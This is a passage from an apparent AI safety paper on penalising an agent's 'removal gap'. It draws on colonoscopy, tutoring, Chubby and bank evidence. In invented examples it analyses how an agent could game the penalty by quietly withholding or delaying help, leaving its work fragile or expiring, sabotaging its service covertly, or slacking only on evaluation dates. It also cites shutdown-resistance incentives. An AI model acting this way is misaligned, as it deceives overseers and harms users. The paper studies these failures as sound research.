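The best-known evidence from a workplace comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to detect adenomas in late 2021. After that, colonoscopies were done with or without the system depending on the date. The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

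In the three months before the AI arrived, the detection rate was 28.4 percent. In the three months after, it was 22.4 percent in examinations without AI and 25.3 percent in those with it. If the earlier rate stands in for W_never, the harm left behind is 6.0 points and the removal gap is 2.9. The benefit is −3.1 points, because the doctors found adenomas less often with the AI than they had before it arrived.

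If those figures are right, a hospital that compared its AI days with its other days would see better results with the AI and keep it, even though patients had been better off before the hospital adopted it. But the uncertainty is large. The fall of 6.0 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, but the difference between examinations before the AI was introduced and examinations with it was not statistically significant. The published counts also imply an interval of roughly −1.5 to 7.5 points for the removal gap, so there may have been no gap.

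Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that doctors in earlier trials, which had found large gains from such systems, may have performed worse than usual in the examinations without AI because they were already used to having it. The reported benefit would then have been the removal gap. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell whether this happened without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had worked with AI.

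The 22.4 percent is an imperfect estimate of W_off too, because it describes a temporary absence: these doctors still had the AI on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that removed the AI completely. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. It counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so only the differences are even loosely comparable with the Polish figures.

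| Percent of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards | Benefit | Harm left behind | Removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | −3.1 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | −1.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 7.6 | −4.4 | 3.2 |

The only statistically significant change in the Norwegian trial was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they used the AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss of skill after it was removed, and they suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the system. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but may not have time to do so when the system fails.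 The timing of the measurement therefore matters, because W_off can be much lower in the first week than over a year.

Critics have also questioned whether the Polish doctors lost any skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients before and after differed, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI, and the reviewers treat the Polish study as an early signal, which seems right. The study makes it plausible that an AI system can leave harm behind in a hospital, but the size and duration of that harm are still uncertain.

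### Why W_never becomes harder to know

W_never is the weakest number in both colonoscopy studies. It is how well the doctors would have done later if the AI had never come, but each study estimated it from the period before the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that researchers use "baseline" for both an earlier measurement and a control group without AI, which are not equivalent.

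Performance before the AI was introduced and W_never can differ within months. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the four centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. That increase would have happened with or without AI, and if busier doctors find fewer adenomas, the true W_never was below 28.4 percent and the harm was smaller than 6.0 points. In Norway, the bias could be in the opposite direction. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and they would probably have improved in that time anyway. If they would have reached 38 percent without ever using the AI, their 36.3 percent would be a small lasting harm instead of a gain.

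Researchers can correct for some of this by extending the trend from before deployment and comparing later results with it, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends. In the paper's illustration, an organization does worse after deployment than the trend predicted. Comparing the organization with a similar one that has no AI is better still, provided the two would otherwise have changed in parallel.

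Both methods get weaker as the years pass. Eventually the old trend is a poor guide to the present. Similar organizations adopt AI themselves, and people who are used to it may refuse to join a control group. Without the agent, the clinic might by now have hired another doctor, bought a rival's software or closed. Naiff and Goel note that a baseline in which the agent never acted requires counterfactual reasoning about the past, and that even trivial acts can change the distant future unpredictably. An estimate of W_never can at best cover the predictable differences.

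The removal gap avoids this difficulty because W_never cancels out of it. People can also check it to some extent by switching the agent off for a week and seeing how they manage. Lasting harm and the lasting trace both depend on W_never, so an error in it can change which behaviour scores highest. Suppose the clinic's designers estimate W_never at 40 when the true value is 50, and penalize lasting harm with β = 0.5. Full service appears to leave only 5 points of harm and scores 77.5, while training scores 76, so the agent chooses full service. With the correct figure, full service would have scored 72.5 and the agent would have trained the staff.

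## Withholding and delaying benefits

An agent can shrink the removal gap by raising W_off, so that people manage better alone, or by lowering W_on, which only makes the agent less useful. Whether lowering W_on pays depends on how much task reward the agent gives up. Let r be the reward the agent earns for each point of W_on. If it holds back d points of benefit and W_off stays the same, then

change in score = β × d − r × d = (β − r) × d

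so holding back pays whenever β is greater than r.

If the task reward tracks W_on exactly, r is 1 and withholding benefits raises the agent's score only when β exceeds 1, the same threshold above which idling scored higher in the clinic example. A designer who knows this can choose a lower weight. But many rewards stop tracking welfare at some point, and from then on r is 0. Suppose an agent sets up a stock-control system for a shop and then runs it, but receives its whole reward on the day the system goes live. After that day, a slower or less reliable service narrows the gap without reducing the agent's task reward, so letting the service get worse raises the agent's score at any positive β.

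Targets have a similar effect. A help-desk agent might earn full reward for any reply within 24 hours. Customers would rather have the reply in ten minutes, but the faster reply earns nothing extra and makes the agent harder to give up. Even a tiny β then makes waiting until the deadline the agent's best choice, and its owners will see an agent that always meets its target.

Benefits that nobody thought to reward also have an r of 0. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a way, with no drawbacks, to take carbon dioxide out of the air while doing its other work, and note that an ordinary impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. A gap penalty is somewhat milder because carbon the agent has already stored stays stored after the agent is removed, so it counts equally in W_on and W_off. The penalty applies only to the future storage that would stop without the agent.

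### Waiting to deliver

An agent with a one-time reward can also gain by finishing late. Suppose it earns 10 for delivering a tool, and the tool is worth 4 per period to people for as long as the agent keeps it running. With β at 0.5, the charge is 2 for every period from delivery to a fixed end at period 12. Delivery in period t leads to 13 − t charges:

score = 10 − 2 × (13 − t)

| Delivery | Total charge | Agent's score | Value to people |
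|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 24 | −14 | 48 |
| Period 6 | 14 | −4 | 28 |
| Period 8 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Period 12 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each period of waiting adds 2 to the score, so the agent does best by delivering at the last moment, when people get a single period of use. Waiting is still best under a smaller charge. At 0.1 per period, delivery in period 1 scores 8.8 and delivery in period 12 scores 9.9. Rewarding use instead of delivery would reverse the incentive. If the weight stayed at 0.5 but the agent earned 4 for each period of use instead of 10 on delivery, it would keep 2 per period after the charge, and would score 24 by delivering at once and 2 by waiting until the end.

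Impatience would also help, but only if the agent were very impatient. If the agent values each period at a fixed fraction of the one before, waiting one more period delays the reward of 10 and avoids a charge of 2, so the agent does better by waiting unless that fraction is below 0.8. Turner and colleagues used 0.996 in their gridworlds. At that rate, any charge above 0.04 per period would make the agent wait.

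The agent's gain from waiting also depends on the fixed end. If the charges instead ran for 12 periods after delivery, however late it came, waiting would reduce them only through discounting. But the charges would then total 24 against a reward of 10, so the agent would do better never to deliver.

The closest experimental parallel is the vase on the conveyor belt, where the inaction baseline also penalized the agent again at every step for a single rescue. The stepwise baseline avoided this, but a gap penalty does not, because people can decide to remove the agent in any period, and a penalty applied every period penalizes the agent repeatedly for the same action. Turner's agent with the dog also avoided penalties by waiting, although under a different measure.

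### Agents that do nothing

Researchers already knew that a heavy impact penalty can stop an agent from acting. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent without rollouts never reached its goal when the penalty weight, β, was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses all its ability to pursue the other goals that the penalty tracks. The researchers had scaled that ability to 1, so the penalty before weighting is also 1. The net reward for reaching the goal is therefore 1 − β, or 0.33 at their usual weight of 0.67. The threshold is known in advance only because of this scaling. A removal gap measured in days of waiting or missed payments would need its own conversion.

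Designers often start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent behaves well. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a fixed step skips it, taking the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. In their example, the controller of a chemical plant is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste. The plant doesn't run at a high weight, but at a lower one it may run on a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic.

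Krakovna and colleagues describe a related drawback. Penalizing gains as well as losses protected the off-switch in their test, but it can also hinder desirable change.

Delay and withholding after payment are harder to catch than idling. A designer can see that something is wrong when a plant sits idle, but an agent that delivers in period 12 has completed its task. Tuning won't reveal the problem either, because cutting β from 0.5 to 0.05 doesn't change the best delivery date.

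### A school trial of two tutors

When a pupil asks for an answer, a good teacher often withholds it and gives a hint, because the pupil will later have to do without the teacher. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor that gave answers with one that gave hints, in a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey.

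In the autumn of 2023, researchers ran four 90-minute sessions in about fifty mathematics classes, covering roughly 15 percent of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

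Only the practice period differed between groups. Some classes had their books and notes. Others also had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT, with instructions to help with the problem. A third group had GPT-4 with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The teachers gave this tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the average scores, adjusted for pupils' previous grades and for differences in teachers and graders.

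| Percent of full marks | Practice, with any tutor | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted tutor | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the unrestricted tutor did 48 percent better than the control group in practice and 17 percent worse in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but their exam results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the control group, which used books and notes. The hints therefore prevented the harm without measurably improving exam results. Pupils took the exam straight after practice, so the trial did not measure how long the harm lasted.

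The hint-giving tutor had the right solutions in its instructions, but the unrestricted tutor did not. When Bastani and colleagues gave the unrestricted tutor each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. This probably explains some of the difference in practice scores, but it is less likely to explain the exam results. When the unrestricted tutor tended to make errors of logic on a practice problem, pupils did no worse than otherwise expected on the matching exam problem, which suggests that false explanations had not misled them. Pupils mostly just asked for the answer, and arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores about as much as errors of logic, although they could have caught the arithmetic errors themselves. These findings suggest that pupils were copying. A trial in which both tutors had the solutions would settle whether unequal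 access to them affected the exam results.

Pupils with the unrestricted tutor did not realize they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A designer who used pupils' satisfaction as a proxy for welfare would have missed the difference in W_off.

The gap penalty could miss it as well. No pupils took the exam with a tutor, but the practice and exam problems were similar enough to estimate the removal gap roughly by adding the gain in practice to the loss in the exam. This gives 13.7 + 5.4 = 19.1 points for the unrestricted tutor and 36.1 + 0.4 = 36.5 for the hint-giving one. The hint-giving tutor did less harm but has nearly twice the gap, because it helped pupils much more while they had it. If the reward tracked practice scores and β were below 1, the hint-giving tutor would still score higher, since its pupils did better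 both with and without access. With a one-time reward, the penalty would favour the unrestricted tutor, even though it left pupils worse off.

### Which kinds of help leave people able to cope

Other studies also link ready-made answers to worse performance later, though the evidence is mostly correlational. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, people who mainly asked the AI for answers and people who asked for hints had scored about the same before the AI was available. By the final test, those who asked for answers had fallen 11 percentage points from their earlier score, while those who asked for hints had risen 5. The similar earlier scores make it less likely that weaker participants chose to ask for answers, but the earlier test had only three easy problems and may have missed differences between the groups.

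Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, also studied the assistant's behavior. In one of their two studies, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with an AI coach and then two similar endgames alone. The coach had access to the best move for each position and could reveal it on request. The more often it described the position on the board, the better people later played alone (a correlation of 0.23). The more often it supplied the move, the worse they later played (−0.24). Requests for the solution correlated with higher scores with the coach (0.38) and lower scores afterwards (−0.22), which matches the pattern of a high W_on and a low W_off.

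These correlations are modest, and Li and colleagues did not control how people talked to the coach. They also compared the whole group with 100 people who had never had a coach. The coached players ended the assisted game with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for the others, and the two groups did about equally well in the later games. So an assistant that gives answers on request does not necessarily do harm on average.

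Withholding can also go too far. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews a small study in which users of a chatbot that answered everything did better on an immediate test than users of a Socratic one, which replied with questions. Most users of the Socratic chatbot had stopped engaging with it. The paper also describes a two-year school trial in which a coaching tutor produced only small gains, no greater than those from ordinary practice software.

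OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* reports a randomized study of study mode, a ChatGPT setting meant to guide students through a problem. Students with study mode scored about 15 percent higher on microeconomics exams than students without AI, but in neuroscience the company could not distinguish their results from those of students using traditional online resources. Because the higher scores are relative to students who had no AI, they cannot show whether withholding answers caused the improvement.

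An assistant may not need to withhold anything. In a trial with 704 learners that Richardson and colleagues describe, telling people how they had been using an assistant made them less likely to ask it for answers, and they later did better without it. Rewarding them for using less help changed neither their requests for answers nor their later performance. Richardson and colleagues conclude that designers should ask which parts of an activity to leave to the person, instead of how much help to give. They are defending a theory that predicts this, and they acknowledge that the school trial in Turkey is the only adequately large randomized comparison of how the two kinds of assistant affect later unaided performance. Still, the principle fits the Turkish results, where the tutor that withheld answers gave more effective help.

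### When withholding is wanted

People want an agent to withhold help when this raises W_off. They do not want it to withhold help when this only lowers W_on. A rise in W_off can still cost too much, and how much it is worth depends on how likely people are to lose the agent. If that chance is p, whether they remove it or it breaks down, then

expected welfare = (1 − p) × W_on + p × W_off

This is the agent's score under a gap penalty when the task reward equals W_on, with p in place of β. A weight of 0.1 therefore makes the agent behave as it should if people had a 10 percent chance of losing it. A weight of 1 corresponds to certain loss, and a weight above 1 corresponds to no probability, which also explains why it produces useless agents.

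Suppose withholding help lowers W_on by d and raises W_off by u. If p is the chance of removal, withholding raises expected welfare when p × u is greater than (1 − p) × d. A pupil is certain to lose the tutor on exam day, so p is 1 for that day and any increase in W_off is worthwhile. A shopkeeper whose agent files her tax return may have a 5 percent chance of losing the agent in a given year. Teaching her to file it herself would then have to raise W_off by more than 19 points for each point it lowered W_on, and she would be right to want the return filed without a lesson. If u is 0, withholding never raises expected welfare, whatever the chance of removal.

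### Is lost benefit the price of keeping shutdown possible?

The formula treats the chance of removal as fixed, but a smaller gap makes people more willing to shut the agent down, even if the gap shrank only because the agent became less useful. Somebody who worries about dangerous agents might therefore accept the lost benefit in exchange for an off-switch that people will use.

Suppose an agent plans routes for a haulage firm. It can give full service, withhold some of it, or spend some of its time training the dispatchers. The numbers in this example are again invented.

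| What the agent does | W_on | W_off | Removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives full service | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Holds back | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Trains the dispatchers | 85 | 65 | 20 |

Suppose the agent has a flaw that will cost the firm 60, but the managers estimate the cost at 30. If the agent provides full service, they keep it, since 90 − 30 is more than 40, and they end up with 90 − 60 = 30. If the agent has been holding back, they shut it down and end up with 40. The objection is right that withholding can save people from their own mistake. But withholding gains them only 10 when the flaw is present and loses them 30 when it isn't, so it produces a net gain on average only if such a flaw is present more than three quarters of the time.

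A worse flaw strengthens the case for withholding benefits. If the true cost were 1,000 and the managers still estimated 30, withholding would be worthwhile even if the flaw were present only about 3 percent of the time. People who fear rare disasters could reasonably accept withholding if they had no alternative.

Training the dispatchers is a cheaper alternative. The gap is again 20, so the managers would shut the agent down on the same evidence, but they would be left with 65 instead of 40. Training is worthwhile if the smaller flaw is present more than an eighth of the time, or the larger one about 0.5 percent of the time. By this measure, the two agents are equally easy to give up, but holding back leaves the firm no better prepared for removal. A firm that pays extra to keep a second supplier also accepts a loss for independence, but it can turn to that supplier if the first one fails.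 Buying less from its only supplier would not give it that protection.

For some work, people may be unable to learn to do without the agent, so the only way to narrow the gap is to lower W_on. People can still make that choice themselves by limiting how much of the work they hand over, and they will know what they are giving up. If the agent makes the choice by quietly holding back, the managers see a W_on of 60 and have no reason to suspect that it could have been 90.

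## Making contributions deliberately fragile

An agent that gives people its full service can still affect how much of its work survives its removal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clinic's agent invents a better way to schedule appointments, raising welfare from 50 to 80. It can document the method and set it up in software the staff already use, so that welfare would fall only to 75 if the clinic shut the agent down. Or it can keep the method inside a program that stops when the agent stops, so that welfare would fall back to 50. W_never is 50 in both cases.

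| How the agent builds the improvement | W_on | W_off | Removal gap | Lasting harm | Lasting trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents it | 80 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Makes it stop with the agent | 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The clinic gets the same results from either version as long as the agent runs, but which version earns the agent a higher score depends on the penalty. With a task reward equal to W_on and β at 0.5, the documented version scores 77.5 and the fragile one 65 under a penalty on the gap. Under a penalty on the lasting trace, they score 67.5 and 80. The trace penalty again counts lasting good against the agent, in this case 25 points of it.

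Under a penalty on lasting harm, the two versions tie at 80 only if documentation takes none of the agent's time. If writing it lowers W_on to 79, the agent skips it at every value of β, because there is no harm for the documentation to prevent. The gap penalty makes the same documentation worthwhile once β exceeds 1/26, or about 0.04. So the lasting-harm penalty, which did best when the danger was that staff would lose their skills, here leads the agent to leave its work fragile by not documenting it.

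The trace penalty offers some protection here if the designers' measure of welfare is wrong, because a supposed improvement that vanishes with the agent is easy to get rid of. Durable work offers the same protection when people know how to undo it. The staff can throw away a manual they don't like, and they can keep one that turns out to be good.

### Work that expires

The gap penalty favours durable work only if the work is still there when the penalty applies. Suppose the agent receives all its reward on delivery, and the designers measure the removal cost on one known date. The agent could build the scheduling system to stop working the day before. On that date the clinic would be at 50 whether the agent stayed, was removed, or had never been there, so all three measures would be zero.

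Under the gap penalty, letting the documented version expire changes the agent's score for the measured period by 5β − 30r, where r is again the reward per point of W_on. At r = 1, this raises the score only if β is above 6, because durable work leaves only a small gap to remove. For the fragile version, expiry is plain withholding, so it raises the score whenever β is greater than r. If the agent is rewarded on delivery, r is zero, and the agent gains by letting either version expire.

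Work that expires may look ordinary. A password lapses after 90 days, a licence runs out, or a script contains a list of public holidays that ends in December. Some of these limits, such as temporary passwords, are good practice, so an inspector could not condemn the agent just for setting one. It matters more whether somebody at the clinic knows when the work expires and can renew it without the agent.

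A grimmer version came up in discussions of Turner's checklist, in which a cancer cure also kills the patient at the moment the cancer would have. After that date, there is no measurable difference from the world without the cure. Turner wasn't sure this counted as offsetting, because he doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an action's later effects from one another.

The natural fix is to reward the agent for as long as its work lasts, as Krakovna and colleagues proposed for the rescued vase. But Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing the task has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. They also point out that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may be large enough to make it pursue the finished state regardless of side effects.

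### Unreliable service and the backup it encourages

An agent can also make its service unreliable, so that people keep a backup. This case is awkward for critics of the penalty because W_off actually rises.

When the clinic's agent is in full service, W_on is 80 and W_off is 35 because the staff have forgotten how to do the work. If the agent breaks down every few days, the staff will keep their paper appointment book and stay in practice. Suppose this keeps W_off at 50, while the breakdowns lower W_on to 74. The gap shrinks from 45 to 24, and at β = 0.5 the agent's score rises from 57.5 to 62. Training the staff openly scored 63, one point more, so an agent whose task reward fully counted the breakdowns would train them instead. But if the task reward omits just two of the six points lost to breakdowns, perhaps because nobody logs failures after hours, unreliability scores 64.

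Google's experience with a system called Chubby bears on whether people respond to failures by keeping a backup. Programs spread over many machines use Chubby to agree on which of them is in charge and to find one another. Google's 2006 paper, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, reports 61 outages over a total of 700 days of operation across a sample of installations. Of these, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, and outages that short barely affected most applications. The nine longer ones amount to about one every 78 days for each installation.

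Even so, developers tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team's system began recovery procedures lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new master server, a routine event that took 14 seconds in one typical case. Many other developers programmed their applications to crash when notified of a switch. Google tried reviewing teams' plans, supplying software that shielded programs from outages, and using the analysis of each outage to make applications less sensitive to the next.

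These measures evidently were not enough for the global version of Chubby, which ran on machines in widely separated parts of the world and hardly ever failed. Teams kept building services that could not work without it. So Google's engineers began taking it down on purpose in any quarter when real failures had not already brought availability below the target. By their own account, this exposed unreasonable dependencies soon after teams had added them.

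Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable systems, draws general advice from the episode under the heading "Don't overachieve". If a service does much better than its published target, users come to rely on the better performance. Besides occasional outages, the chapter suggests slowing some requests or designing the system so that it is no faster when few people are using it. Both methods withhold performance the service could provide, and the people recommending them had no penalty to avoid.

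The evidence comes from the engineers who ran the system and includes no figures for how many dependencies the outages exposed. Their account is credible because they were deliberately worsening their own service. It also suggests that mild unreliability isn't enough. Developers who experienced frequent short failures still didn't plan for long ones, so an agent that lowered its removal cost this way would probably have to fail badly enough to harm its users.

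### Planned outages and sabotage

The clinic might even gain from an unreliable agent. By the rule for withholding, giving up 6 points of W_on for 15 points of W_off raises expected welfare if the chance of losing the agent is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. If the agent's secret breakdowns can benefit people on balance, why do they count as sabotage when Chubby's outages do not?

Part of the answer is consent. The people responsible for Chubby chose to interrupt it, and could stop if the outages did more harm than good. Consent doesn't require telling every user the date, just as with a fire drill, but users need to know that interruptions will happen. The clinic's staff never had the chance to weigh 6 points against 15. They might have thought that 29 percent greatly overestimated the chance of losing the agent, or they might have preferred training.

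Disclosure also affects how accurately people can judge performance. A planned outage lowers performance to a level the operators have published, which gives users a more accurate idea of what they can count on. Secret breakdowns, like quiet withholding, hide what the agent could have done, so the staff might replace it with a rival worth only 76.

Deliberate outages also differ in how much is lost and who bears the loss. A published target limits the downtime. Google's target for its Compute Engine service is 99.95 percent availability, which allows about 65 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. A contract can also promise customers a rebate when the provider misses its target. The agent's breakdowns have no such limit, and they harm patients, while the agent loses little or nothing if its reward doesn't account for them. The fairest arrangement is for those who would suffer from an outage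 to run the test themselves. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google Cloud advises customers to define how their application normally behaves and then disrupt it deliberately, because an application that depends on constant service will fail in an outage whatever the provider has promised.

Interruptions by responsible operators can still go wrong. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to look for hidden dependencies. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not reach key systems. The engineers called off the test, but they failed to reverse the change and needed up to an hour to restore access by another method. They had reviewed the test thoroughly but had not rehearsed the reversal, and they did not follow a new procedure for informing all the affected services and customers about the outage. The test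 led to a quick repair of the faulty software, but it also disrupted outside users who had not agreed to it.

Some users cannot tolerate even a short interruption. *Planned Power Outages* (2019), a blog post written after deliberate blackouts in California, proposes a test outage whenever an area has gone about a year without a real one. It argues that the electricity grid is reliable enough that people stop preparing for failure, but not reliable enough to justify that. Because some people must keep insulin cold or use a medicine pump that needs power every four hours, the post also calls for insurers to cover backup power for medical equipment and issue it by default. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, also argue that most services can be slightly less than perfectly reliable, but they make exceptions for pacemakers and antilock brakes.

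A clinic can safely test how it manages without an agent for some tasks but not others. It could switch off the agent's appointment scheduling on a quiet afternoon, with the paper book ready and extra staff at the desk. It should not switch the agent off to find out whether anybody still reads urgent test results. An agent that chose which tasks to fail at could take this difference into account only if its reward or penalty reflected it.

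### Stopping a plan that cancels itself

Fragile work can also make stopping an agent more dangerous. Turner's "juggling bombs" are harmless only while the juggler keeps juggling, and a plan that is due to cancel its own effects can have the same defect. Suppose the clinic's agent converts the patient records into its own format, which speeds up referrals, and intends to convert them back on the last day of its contract. The completed plan has no lasting effect on the records, but if the clinic stops the agent halfway, the staff have records they cannot open, and W_off is, say, 20.

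A penalty that applies only at the end does not detect this. Measuring the removal cost throughout does, because midway the gap is 60, and the lasting harm and the lasting trace are both 30. The agent then has a reason to keep the records readable.

Under a trace penalty, however, constant measurement also gives the agent a reason to make its work disappear whenever it is shut down. Suppose the scheduling system vanishes with the agent, leaving the clinic at 20 for a chaotic first week and at 50 for the other 51. The average for the year is about 49.4, so the trace is only 0.6. Suppose instead that the agent leaves a current list of appointments and some notes on unfinished referrals. These keep the clinic at 50 in the first week, and what the staff learn from them raises it to 52 for the rest of the year. The average is about 52 and the trace is 2.0, so the penalty for the orderly shutdown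 is more than three times the penalty for the chaotic one.

A shorter measuring period would give the bad week more weight but would not remove the conflict. A safe stop usually requires the agent to leave something behind, even if only a list of what it was doing, and a trace penalty applies to any good this does beyond restoring people to W_never. The gap penalty avoids this problem in this example, since the notes reduce the gap from 30.6 to 28.0 when W_on is 80.

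People cannot simply forbid plans that cancel their own effects, because much ordinary work involves them. Builders put up scaffolding and take it down, and a technician moves files to a spare server during a repair and then moves them back. Turner listed as an open question whether a measure could allow plans with a large impact partway through but a small one overall, and still be shutdown-safe. He also noted that operations an agent has started may not stop when the agent does. If the clinic's agent had set a separate timer to delete its work, the staff could switch off the agent, find everything in order, and lose the scheduling system a week later.

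## Undoing value before an evaluation

An agent can also stop working during an evaluation and resume afterward. Suppose the clinic's agent receives a task reward of 10 for each month of full service, and its designers penalize it once a year for the removal gap they measure in December. The gap under full service is 45, so with β at 0.5 the penalty is 22.5. If the agent does nothing in December and returns to work in January, the clinic does equally badly in December with or without it, so the designers measure a gap of zero. The agent loses 10 in task reward but avoids a penalty of 22.5, for a net gain of 12.5.

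The clinic runs at 35 that month instead of 80, which is 15 points worse than if it had never had an agent, because the staff have forgotten how to do the work. As with the vase on the conveyor belt, the agent undoes something people wanted because a penalty counts it against the agent. The December charge does not include the longer waits for patients that month.

The designers mistakenly use one month to represent a whole year. Over the twelve months from 1 December, the gap is still 41.25, because the agent will be working for eleven of them. The trick also works only against a penalty on the gap. Lasting harm and the lasting trace are both 15 here whether or not the agent stops, because neither depends on W_on. To lower them for one date, the agent would have to raise W_off temporarily, perhaps by giving staff a refresher course in November that they would forget by March.

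### Averages and random dates

Suppose the designers instead charge the agent for the average of twelve monthly gaps. Stopping in December now lowers the average by 45 ÷ 12 = 3.75 and the charge by 1.875, but the agent still gives up 10 in reward. The next table compares the agent's total for the year under the two charges. It includes an agent that keeps the staff trained all year. This leaves a gap of 26, and we assume it lowers the monthly reward to 9.5.

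| What the agent does | Charge on December's gap | Charge on the yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Serves fully all year | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Serves fully but stops in December | 110 | 89.4 |
| Keeps the staff trained all year | 101 | 101 |

With the December charge, the agent does best by stopping for the month. With the average, it does best by training the staff.

A single measurement on an unannounced date gives the agent the same incentive as the average. If the designers draw one month at random, an agent that stops in any given month has a 1 in 12 chance of avoiding the charge of 22.5, so the expected saving is again 1.875.

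This holds only if the agent can't tell whether the evaluation has already taken place. If it can, and there has been no evaluation by the start of December, the evaluation must come that month and the agent gains 12.5 by stopping. In November the chance would be one half, so stopping would save 11.25 in expectation, which is more than the 10 lost. In October the chance would be a third and the expected saving 7.5, so stopping wouldn't be worthwhile. The designers can avoid this by making a fresh draw every month with a 1 in 12 chance of evaluation, though about a third of years would then have no evaluation.

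Averaging can also fail if the designers measure the gap only on known dates, because the agent may be able to stop for a single day while losing only about 0.33 of reward.

| Days on which designers measure the gap | Reward lost by stopping on all of them | Charge avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 0.3 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| Last day of each quarter | 1.3 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| Last day of each month | 3.9 | 22.5 | 18.6 |
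| Every day | 120 | 22.5 | −97.5 |

Averaging twelve month-end readings barely reduces the gain, because the agent can stop working on those twelve days and work on the other 353, so the average has to cover the days in between as well.

Even a daily average fails if the agent received its whole reward on delivery, because it then loses nothing by stopping. Averaging also doesn't fix a penalty that is too heavy. At β = 5, full service brings a reward of 120 and a yearly charge of 225, while keeping the staff trained brings a reward of 114 and a yearly charge of 130. Both charges exceed the rewards, so under an average the agent does best by staying idle all year. An agent that faces only a December charge works for eleven months and stops for one, so switching to an average leaves the clinic worse off.

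### Banks at the end of the year

Banks have faced a charge of this kind for years, and researchers have studied how they respond. Regulators require the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital, meaning funds that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the rule text from the international body that sets banking standards, starts from the harm to outsiders when a bank has become too big or too entangled with others for anyone to let it fail. That is close to the worry about an indispensable agent. The extra capital has two purposes, according to Germany's central bank in a summary of Pliszka and Schlam's *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*: to cover the added risk, and to give these banks a reason to become less important to the system. (G-SIB stands for global systemically important bank.)

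Each bank receives a score based on more than a dozen indicators, such as its lending to other financial firms and the face value of its derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The score places the bank in one of several bands. SUERF's *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* explains that moving up a band raises a bank's capital requirement by between 0.5 and 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. For a bank with 500 billion euros of such assets, that is at least 2.5 billion euros of capital. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that, in the 2026 list of 29 banks, BNP Paribas moved up from 1.5 to 2 percent and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from 1.5 to 1 percent.

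Banks reported this data as of the last day of their business year, so they could lower the charge by shrinking the scored activities in December and expanding them again afterwards. Regulators call this window dressing.

Several studies have found that banks do this. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that systemically important banks cut a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. The cuts were larger at banks with more to gain from them and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

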